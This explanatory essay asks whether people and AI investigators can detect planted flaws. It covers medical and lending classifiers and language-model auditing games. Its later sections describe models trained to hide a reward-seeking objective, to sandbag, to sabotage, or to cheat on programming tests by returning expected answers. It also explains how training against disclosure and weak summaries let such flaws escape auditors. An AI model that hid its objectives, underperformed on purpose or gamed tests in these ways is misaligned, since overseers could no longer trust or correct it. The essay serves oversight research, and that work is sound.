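The researchers created the pneumonia flaw by training a model to predict age and presenting it as a pneumonia detector. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heat maps, which highlights the chest bones, where low density is a sign of age. The standard model's map for another patient highlights part of a lung. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the flawed models' maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. The team thought this was obvious and expected clinicians to notice it and disregard the estimates.

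Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Estimates alone | Estimates with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Flawed | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians did worse with the flawed model than without any AI. Most of the decline came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. This fits the planted flaws, each of which made the model report a disease too readily.

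Two of these flaws are less absurd than recognising wolves by snow. Pneumonia is more common in old people, and obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so a doctor who worked out what the model used could still have found it sensible. But the vignette already gave the patient's age, so a doctor who also relied on the model would be counting the same evidence twice. Only the image filter used by the COPD model has no connection with disease, which makes that model the cleanest test of whether clinicians notice a spurious feature.

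### What the interval leaves open

Among clinicians who saw flawed estimates, those with heat maps lost 2.3 points less accuracy than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour's team concluded that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm, though the interval also includes a substantial benefit. At the upper end of the interval, heat maps would reduce the 11.3-point loss by 64%, and at the lower end they would increase it to 14.0 points.

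The trial does show that heat maps did not fully reverse the loss. Clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval is a loss of 4.9.

An interval this wide implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true benefit was about 7 points. Even with 457 participants, it could easily have missed a smaller benefit that would matter to a hospital.

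If clinicians used heat maps to recognise bad advice, the maps should have helped much more with the flawed model than with the standard one. They added 2.3 points with the flawed model and 1.5 with the standard one. This 0.8-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the 2.3-point figure alone, so there is little sign that the maps alerted clinicians to bad advice.

These results also don't show how many clinicians noticed the flaw. MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, another copy of the trial record, lists two outcomes, the accuracy of diagnoses and the accuracy of treatment choices. Clinicians who diagnosed pneumonia would get the same score whether they never looked at the highlighted bones or found them odd.

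### Wrong estimates without heat maps

Some of the harm may come from deference, the tendency to follow a model's answer because the model gave it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same kind of patient. The model scored each disease from 0 to 100. Clinicians saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The model was wrong about at least one disease in three of those six cases.

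The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the program withheld the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the program would withhold the score.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
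| Treated a disease that was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a disease untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores led to more unnecessary treatment, and withholding them brought the rate back almost to where it had been without AI, so the scores themselves must have caused the increase. Withholding them did not reduce missed treatments in the same way. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the disease was absent, although everyone who had scores withheld had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

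This result also suggests that heat maps can recover only part of what clinicians lose to a flawed estimate, because a clinician who recognizes the flaw and ignores the estimate is in roughly the position of someone who never saw it. Hiding the wrong scores recovered only 5 of the 12 points that clinicians had lost. The same share of the 11.3-point loss in the 2023 trial would be 4.7 points, well inside the interval of −2.7 to 7.2 for the heat maps' effect. The heat maps may therefore have helped about as much as hiding the estimates would have. The comparison is rough, because the later study measured treatment and used ordinary errors instead of planted flaws.

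Experience with such tools may help. The 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool before lost 9 points with the wrong scores and recovered all 9 when the program withheld those scores. The other 181 lost 12 and recovered 3. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced group included more physicians and more older people.

### Nonsense reasons for a reasonable dose

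In the Michigan trial, the model was flawed and the heat map showed the flaw. In one part of *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead attached false explanations to a working model's advice.

The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the features that raised or lowered each dose. Eight clinicians prescribed doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared these with the doses of an expert panel. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the model's dose and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant on its own. The clinicians' confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

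For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that they attributed each effect to the wrong feature. Experts checked that the resulting reasons could not be true of any patient, even a rare one, and nobody warned the clinicians. The shuffled explanations helped less and sometimes did harm, especially among the four clinicians with at most three years of experience.

He and colleagues conclude that poor explanations can do damage, but it is less clear that the clinicians failed to notice the explanations were poor. A clinician who recognised the reasons as nonsense might well lose confidence in a good dose and change it. The benefit score combines accuracy and confidence, so it would count this as harm whether she had spotted the false reasons or been misled by them. Asking the clinicians whether the reasons made medical sense would have shown which had happened.

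*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which used chest X-rays, also allowed for errors in both the advice and the explanation. Explanations improved performance when they aligned with the advice. In a test with a planted flaw, researchers should therefore record for every case whether the advice was right and whether the explanation looked medically sensible, since clinicians may respond to either.

Few other studies can settle this question. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They rejected another 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had judged the explanations. In several of the 51 studies, explanations based on examples or concepts were associated with both better decisions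 and better opinions of the system. Heat maps and similar displays more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was unclear.

The review calls this evidence fragile, partly because many samples were small. It rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and the insulin test had eight.

### The model that failed every Black man

Outside medicine, people with no special training have judged cases with the help of a discriminatory model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani used records of 20,000 law graduates who took the US bar exam in the 1990s. Their model is a hand-written rule that predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass.

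The rule is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time. The two rules disagree only about Black men. Since the discriminatory rule is less accurate, more of those men must have passed than failed. The difference is 1.1% of all candidates, or about 220 people in a dataset of 20,000.

The researchers randomly assigned 83 online participants to one of three displays. All three showed the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with the others, and profiles of three similar people with their real exam results. Everything on the screen was true, but none of the additions showed which features the model used.

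Each participant predicted the results of eight candidates.

| | Fullest display | Other two displays |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Share of participants' errors that came from following the model | 89.3% | 75.3% |

The difference in agreement is about one more candidate out of eight. The fullest display also raised trust, with an average score of 25.3 compared with 16.8 for the barest display. The group that saw only the added accuracy statistics averaged 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

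With the most basic display, 12 of 28 participants (43%) mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so with the more detailed displays. Nobody in the study stated the rule correctly. Three came close to part of it, for example by naming race and family income.

The group had only 28 people, so the 95% confidence interval for that 43% is wide, from about 27% to 61%. The study also had no fair model for comparison, so some of the 12 might have objected to any model that receives a candidate's race.

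The participants had little chance of finding the whole rule. No display ranked the features by importance, and Correll and colleagues deliberately showed the similar candidates' real results instead of the model's predictions for them. Those predictions would have made the pattern easier to see. Without them, participants had only eight predictions as direct evidence of the rule. The experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about noticing, because participants agreed more with the same model when the display included more irrelevant facts.

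### An accurate explanation that leaves out race

An explanation can also describe a model's answers almost perfectly and still hide a flaw. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed this with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should and should not use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

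The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender but ignoring both of the preferred features. They wrote it as a list of if-then rules, so that they could show it to people directly. They also produced three simpler rule lists as explanations of it. They measured each explanation *E* of the model *B* by its fidelity, the share of defendants for whom both give the same answer:

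$$\text{fidelity}=P\bigl(E(x)=B(x)\bigr)$$

An explanation can have high fidelity without using the same features as the model. If two features always have the same value and the model uses one of them, an explanation that mentions only the other will still match every answer the model gives. With real data the match is less exact, but other facts about a defendant can together stand in for race.

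In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the preferred features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
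| Explanation with the preferred features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to explain by chance. The students knew that race should not count, and nearly all of them rejected the model when they saw race in its rules. The instructions had warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but the warning did not keep them from being misled.

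The other six students could ask for different explanations of the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the approach makes sense because overseers who can choose their own questions depend less on what someone else decided to show them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani omitted race on purpose. An honest developer could produce a similar explanation by accident if the program that generates it is designed to favor short rules and another feature predicts the model's answers just as well as the omitted one. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that an explanation shows the planted feature.

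### Gender and women's colleges

Sometimes the display shows the feature that the model uses, but people don't recognise what it stands for. Such a feature is called a proxy. For example, a lender's model that never receives an applicant's gender can still disadvantage women by marking down graduates of women's colleges.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared a model given each borrower's gender with models given the borrower's university instead, which could hint at gender because some were women's colleges. The researchers invented both details and added them to data on about 14,000 real small loans, assigning genders so that men had repaid on time more often than women. The 350 participants, recruited online, predicted whether applicants would repay on time, and 206 of them also saw a chart of how much each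 feature had counted for or against the applicant.

Participants judged two rounds of ten applicants, five women and five men. In each round the model predicted timely repayment for two of the women and three of the men. The researchers measured fairness by parity, the acceptance rate for women divided by that for men:

$$\text{parity}=\frac{2/5}{3/5}\approx 0.67$$

US anti-discrimination law treats a parity value below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Parity is a coarse measure when calculated for one person, because accepting one more woman would raise it from 0.67 to 1.

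Between the rounds, the researchers told all participants that the model had failed the 0.8 test. They also told some of the participants who saw universities which schools were associated with women. The table shows the significant effects.

| Bias and change | Recognition of unfairness | Parity of participants' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: explanations added | Rose | Fell |
| University: explanations added | No significant change | Fell |
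| Gender: warning added to explanations | No significant change | No significant change |
| University: warning and list of colleges added to explanations | Rose | Rose |

Explanations helped people see the bias when the chart showed "gender" but not when it showed "university". One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but still did not know how to tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating. Others followed the model and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

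The result for gender is more surprising, because participants who saw the explanations were more likely to call the model unfair, yet accepted fewer women than participants who saw only its predictions. The explanations would have seemed successful if the study had measured only whether people noticed the bias, or only accuracy, which the explanations also raised. The researchers had tied gender to repayment in the invented data, so following the bias made predictions more accurate.

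Warning people about the bias undid some of this damage. But in Goyal and colleagues' study, participants who received both explanations and the warning did not make significantly fairer decisions than those who received neither, although they recognised more unfairness.

### Display, task or deference

These experiments suggest three reasons why people follow a flawed model. They may not be able to see the flaw from the display, they may notice it but not know how it should affect the case they are judging, or they may defer to the model's answer regardless of what else they see.

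The bail experiment gives the clearest evidence that the display matters. The model was the same for everyone, but trust ranged from about 10% to 88% depending on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. People can therefore reject a flawed model when they see a feature they already consider unacceptable. A heat map that marks bones is harder to judge, because the doctor must connect the bones with bone density, and bone density with age. The proxy result fits this explanation, since a list of women's colleges made the unfairness easier to recognise.

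The law students, however, were judging a whole model, while a doctor has to judge individual patients. If she discovers that a model relies on age, she still has to decide whether an 80-year-old patient has pneumonia, and the patient may well have it. The sensible response is to return to her own judgement, but that is hard once she has seen a high score. The participants who recognised gender bias but accepted fewer women had a similar difficulty, because they knew that the model was unfair but not which of the rejected women would have repaid a loan.

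Deference to the model best explains the false diagnoses. Wrong scores increased unnecessary treatment by 15 points even without a heat map, and the increase nearly disappeared when the program withheld the scores. Most of the harm from the flawed models of 2023 also came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that were absent. The heat maps didn't correct this, and the trial can't show whether clinicians misread them or understood them and still followed the model's estimate.

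Researchers can measure deference directly by recording a person's answer before and after she sees the model's. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{model's answer}-\text{first answer}}$$

If a doctor first puts the likelihood of pneumonia at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 90% and settles on 60%, the weight she gives the model's advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the model and 1 if she adopts its answer.

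Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured weight of advice among ten clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model had no planted flaw. Its estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, which was not a significant improvement. The average weight of advice was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, and this difference was not significant either. But two clinicians agreed with the model on every image in both rounds, while another agreed on only about a third. An average would hide the two people most likely to accept a flawed estimate, so researchers should report the weight for each participant.

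Researchers could separate the three causes by randomly assigning clinicians to see the age-based pneumonia estimate alone, with its heat map, or with a sentence such as "This estimate depends only on the patient's age." The clinicians would record a diagnosis before and after seeing each estimate. After the last case, they would say what they thought the model relied on and whether a hospital should use it.

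| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Clinicians name age after reading the sentence but not after seeing the heat map | The display is hard to read |
| They name age and reject the model for hospital use, but can't say what to do with its estimates | The task is unclear |
| They name age and say they would ignore the estimate, but their diagnoses still move towards it | Deference |

The sentence must be as prominent as the heat map, or the comparison would partly measure how noticeable each one is. Some of the patients should also have pneumonia, so that clinicians can't do well just by rejecting every high estimate.

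## The same kind of test with language models

A language model, the kind of model that chatbots run on, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Like a classifier, it can rely on an irrelevant feature. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained language models to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Some models favoured rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis when the patient was a woman. Others favoured aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients.

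The researchers checked each flaw with a test much like the spurious score. They wrote two sets of questions that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant trait, and kept a model only if it gave the biased answer often when the patient had the trait and rarely otherwise. An AI investigator then saw ten of the model's answers to questions that included the trait, questioned the model for up to 15 turns, and described the bias. Another AI scored the description from 1 to 5.

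Across 163 models, the investigator did best on race and worst on age. When it could only converse with a model, its success depended heavily on whether the model's step-by-step reasoning gave the patient's trait as a reason (a rank correlation of 0.79). That reasoning is an explanation anyone can read, but a model can use a trait without mentioning it. All 163 models were biased, so the study could not measure a false alarm rate.

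### What carries over and what changes

Researchers still plant a flaw, don't tell the investigators what it is, and check their answers against it. They call the flawed model a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals, and the test an auditing game. The medical questions had fixed answer choices, like a classifier's categories, but most tests of language models concern a tendency in open conversation, such as flattering the user.

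| | Classifier | Language model in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Reliance on a feature such as a tag | A tendency such as flattery |
| Where it appears | In inputs with the feature | In certain conversations, which the investigator may have to bring about |
| Investigator's task | Judge the outputs on display | Choose questions, then describe the tendency |
| Marking | Compare the verdict with the spurious score | Decide whether the description matches the planted tendency |

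The biggest change with language models is that participants have to choose the questions. In a heat-map study, a participant sees the tag if the researchers display a tagged picture. Someone investigating a language model that distorts its advice on one topic will see nothing odd until she raises that topic.

An AI investigator also needs a different kind of blinding, because it may be able to read the code that contains the flaw. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) addressed this by limiting its investigator, GPT-6 Astra, to sending patient data to a prediction model and doing calculations with the results. The researchers added the flaw inside the tool that returned the predictions, removed revealing details from its error messages, and checked that flawed and sound models returned output in the same form.

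### Human teams

Many of these studies build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to disclose this objective. Three of four blinded human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' tools included a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to name. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues attribute the successful teams' results to inspecting such features.

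The result shows that people can find a planted objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would. The 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 30% to 95%. The game also didn't include a model without a planted objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. A blinded team of three or four people examined five models, two of which performed worse on tests than they could. After 160 person-hours, the team had caught one flawed model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of two and a half for coin flips.

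The people who prepared the unflawed models had deliberately given them odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. These habits misled the team much as a heat map misleads people when it marks a tag the classifier ignores. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that testing one team on five models is not enough to establish a general false alarm rate.

### An AI investigator with ten guesses

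Few people have the skills for an auditing game, and they can't repeat one once they know the answer, whereas an AI investigator can start afresh as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from the language model developer Anthropic, describes such an investigator and how it performed on the 2025 game by Marks and colleagues. It succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on an early idea within a single run. When the researchers combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Even that figure may overstate the investigator's ability, because they had used the same game to develop it.

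AuditBench extends the approach to 56 language models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models either on sample conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and used one of two kinds of training to teach each model not to disclose it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

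The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. It was told that the tested model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 for each tested model.

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
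| Chat and summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and the best tool | 58.0% |

With the best tool, a helper model wrote many varied pieces of text, the tested model continued them, and the investigator read the results. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. In the hardest group, whose models had learned from sample conversations and received the more effective training against disclosure, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who doesn't know which group a new model resembles can't assume the 58% applies to it.

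These hit rates are generous, since an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Some behaviours are also easy to guess. Someone asked to list ten likely faults of a chatbot might include flattery without ever talking to it. Running the same investigator on the original model, before any behaviour was planted, would show how often its lists contain a "correct" answer by luck. Researchers could also count only the top guess, which is closer to what a developer needs when deciding whether to release a model.

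### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which bring up the right evidence often fail to help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator was sometimes given a simpler version of the best tool, without the helper model, but never used it in two-thirds of those runs. With this version available, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained models whose behaviour the full version reliably brought out.

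A tool can also draw attention away from better methods. The summaries raised the investigator's success at identifying a model that gives in to mistaken users from 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat to 41, but lowered it from 60 runs to 37 for a model that withholds information to protect animals. When the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the tested model about a third as often. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, practitioners with static displays of a model's behaviour similarly spent far less time on their task.

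In other cases, the investigator saw the evidence but did not work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. With another model, the summaries plainly described growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

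This last failure most resembles that of people who see a revealing heat map and don't act on it. The investigator had to connect file formats to cheating, much as the clinicians in the Michigan trial had to connect highlighted bones to age. But the investigator only had to name the behaviour, so its failures can't come from noticing a flaw and tolerating it.

When the investigator did ask questions based on the evidence, a tool could help a lot. With a document-trained model that argued against regulating AI, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and 8 of 16 using the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to regulation and criticism of governments, and the investigator then asked about specific policies until the bias appeared.

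### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Most of these behaviours come from narrow training, a short extra round of training on the behaviour alone. Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how easily a behaviour can be detected with tools. They used seven methods to train small language models to show three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, then compared what could be detected inside them with four tools.

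The results varied widely with the training method. Tools often did worse when the researchers mixed the behaviour into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. They usually did much worse still when a fresh model had learned the behaviour by imitating a flawed model's answers. A tool's score on one collection of planted behaviours may therefore depend as much on how researchers planted them as on the tool.

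*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explains that narrow training can make a test too easy because it can leave traces of the planted topic in the model's internal activity even when nobody has mentioned the topic. An investigator can then look for whatever seems out of place. A naturally occurring error is usually caused by something in the conversation itself, so nothing seems out of place. The high scores that Cardozo and colleagues reported for image classifiers may also reflect a test that was too easy.

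Their alternative starts from behaviour that nobody planted:

1. Run a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have an AI investigator pick out an unexpected behaviour.
3. Let it change the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measure how often the behaviour occurs each time.
4. Have another AI judge how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

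In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function that generated random numbers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but it added the second input to a random whole number smaller than the first. With inputs 10 and 2, it gives numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made a mistake of this kind in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. Renaming the inputs showed that the original names had misled the model, in the same way as adding a tag to an X-ray.

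Karvonen and colleagues then used such experiments to test explanations. A second AI read a conversation and estimated the probability that a given change to the prompt would alter the tested model's behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three kinds had helped in auditing games. The result held for two tested models and for predictors from three companies, so it was probably not caused by a weak predictor.

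The tools usually mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. One tool explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Heat maps also fail to show that a detail caused the behaviour.

The experiments provide a known answer without a planted flaw, which makes the test more realistic. But anyone who can run the changed prompt doesn't need a tool to predict the result, so the tools' failure matters mainly as a warning about questions that such experiments can't settle. Researchers also don't know which flaws the initial search missed, so they still have to plant flaws to measure a hit rate.

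### AI judges of research proposals

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in research proposals and asked language models to find them. They wrote proposals for experiments based on published machine-learning papers, then made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. The median edit changed only 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the 1,858 pairs, the edit changed a second factor along with the one under study, so the result could no longer show which one mattered.

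Each judge saw both versions and chose the one it considered sounder, then chose again with the order reversed. Its answer counted as correct only if it was right both times.

| Judge and task | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, right in both orders | 77.9% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, right in both orders | 43% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, each order counted separately | 66% | 50% |
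| Claude Opus 5, proposals scored one at a time | 68.8% | 50% |

The two middle rows imply that Opus 4.6 changed its choice in about 46% of pairs when the order of the proposals was reversed. When it was right in only one order, its reasons for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, yet it preferred the flawed proposal in the other order. Judges also excused flaws as standard practice or mistook extra detail for rigour. Some participants in the 2020 dog-breed study similarly recommended a flawed model despite its heat maps.

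Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from pairs that contain no real flaw. Reviewers with graduate training examined a sample, from which Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. If Opus 5 did no better than chance on the rest, it was right on about 87% of the valid pairs. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for several models, so accuracy on unselected proposals would probably be higher.

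The last row of the table is the most relevant to oversight, because a reviewer normally receives one proposal without a sound version to compare it with. Every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested did 4 to 19 points worse when judging a single proposal than when comparing two.

On a harder subset, AI judges were more accurate when told that one of the two proposals contained a flaw, and more accurate still when told what kind of flaw it was. Some human participants also benefited from being informed. The human reviewers saw the differences highlighted and knew that each pair contained an altered version, so their answers don't show how well people would do without that help.

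### Whether AI overseers share the human limits

AI overseers remove some practical limits because they can question a model for hours, repeat an investigation hundreds of times, and read more conversations than any team of people. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used an automated investigator to produce about 2,100 test conversations. The study, also from Anthropic, covered three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two sound ones.

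On its own, the automated investigator exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but for the other two models, the overall report omitted this evidence and the average scores barely reflected it. A human researcher who used the same material classified all five models correctly within two hours, mainly by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about less obvious flaws.

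What AI investigators are told can also affect their results, though not consistently. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave investigators records of the tested model's behaviour on a related test. In one pairing of investigator and model, the average score for cheating on programming tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A short description of the related test, without the records, produced most of the effect. For two other behaviours, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, the researchers found no consistent effect. A low score may therefore mean that the investigator did not know how to bring the behaviour out.

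Better models may narrow the gap. Opus 5 was far more accurate than Opus 4.6 on the research proposals, and newer models have overtaken the investigator that produced AuditBench's figures. But few studies have given people and AI the same task. In the game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams succeeded, while Anthropic's pooled investigator from 2025 succeeded 42% of the time. Four teams are too few for a firm comparison.

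The evidence so far suggests that AI overseers help with people's lack of time and attention but, like people, have difficulty recognising what a piece of evidence means and giving it enough weight. They also introduce a new weakness when they condense thousands of conversations into one report. Developers who use AI overseers should have a person read the most suspicious conversations in full rather than rely on the summary alone. They should also test this combination of AI and human review on models with planted flaws and on sound models, because Treutlein and colleagues' successful result comes from one researcher and five models.

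## From a test result to a claim about human oversight

The detection rate in a test measures how well certain people judged certain models under test conditions. Suppose a company tells a hospital that overseers caught 70% of the flawed models in a test, so the knee X-ray model will be safe with an engineer in charge of it. To apply the 70% to the hospital, someone has to work out how conditions there differ from the test and whether each difference would raise or lower the figure.

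### How tests differ from ordinary work

| In a typical test | At work | Effect on the test's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants expect something to be wrong | Overseers expect the model to work | Raises it, often along with false alarms |
| About half the models are flawed | Few are | Raises it |
| The flaw is easy to see and name | It may be spread over scanners, departments and patients | Raises it |
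| Participants have minutes for each case | Overseers may have seconds | Raises it |
| Training lasts a few minutes | Overseers may use the system for months | Usually lowers it |
| The task is unfamiliar | It is the overseer's own speciality | Lowers it |
| Participants see only what the researchers display | Overseers may be able to examine the data and test the model | Lowers it |
| Participants work alone | Overseers can ask colleagues | Lowers it |
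| Nothing depends on the answer | Patients do | Probably lowers it |

Months of experience may teach an overseer where a model goes wrong, but they can also make her careless. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system works reliably, people reasonably turn their attention to other tasks, and that this can become a habit if nothing bad happens for a while.

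A test result is an upper bound on overseers' performance at work if every relevant difference makes the test easier than the job, and a lower bound if every relevant difference makes it harder. Most tests are easier in some ways and harder in others, so their results are neither. In the Michigan trial, for example, clinicians had an unfamiliar tool and no patient to examine, but they also worked without the interruptions of a hospital ward.

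Researchers can design a test to put an upper or lower bound on how well overseers detect flawed models. For an upper bound, they would train participants thoroughly, tell them which features might be present, and give them plenty of time and access to the data. If participants still can't tell flawed models from sound ones, overseers with the same display and fewer advantages are unlikely to. For a lower bound, researchers would withhold these advantages and plant a flaw at least as hard to see as the ones they expect in practice. If participants still do well, overseers in an easier position should too.

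The bound should cover both the hit rate and the false alarm rate and include a margin of error. If none of 20 well-prepared participants catches a flaw, the true hit rate could still be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

### When flawed models are rare

Suppose an overseer rejects 70% of flawed models and 40% of sound ones, as with display A in the scoring example. If 2% of models are flawed, then out of 1,000 models she rejects 14 of the 20 flawed ones and 392 of the 980 sound ones. Only 14 of her 406 rejections, about 3.4%, are correct.

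In general, if *p* is the share of models that are flawed, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the share of rejections that are correct is

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

| Share of models that are flawed | Rejections that are correct | Approved models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many tests | 64% | 33% |
| 10% | 16% | 5% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 1% |

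The last column shows how easily a company could make this overseer look effective. The company could truthfully report that 99% of the models she approved were sound, but 98% would have been sound if she had approved everything. She halved the share of flawed models in use, but she also rejected 392 sound ones.

For half of her rejections to be correct, her false alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to about 1.4%. Few people could achieve that by looking at heat maps, but a second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the hospital tests every rejected model by adding and removing the suspicious feature, and this test correctly flags 95% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. About 13 flawed and 20 sound models would still be rejected, so 40% of the final rejections would be correct.

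This calculation assumes that the overseer's hit rate stays at 70% when flaws are rare, which is optimistic. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe's team found that rarity mainly raised the threshold of evidence people needed to report a target. They could still tell pictures with a target from pictures without one about as well as when targets were common.

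If the same happened to the overseer with display A, she would raise fewer false alarms but miss more flaws. If her sensitivity stayed at 0.78 and her false alarm rate were 10%, her hit rate would be 31%. She would catch about 6 of the 20 flawed models and reject 98 sound ones. The comparison is loose, because searching a picture takes seconds and evaluating a model can take days. Still, the hit rate in a test where half the models are flawed is a poor predictor of the hit rate in a workplace where very few models are.

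### People who know that the model is usually right

An overseer of a good model also knows that its answers are usually correct. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in this position in two experiments with language models.

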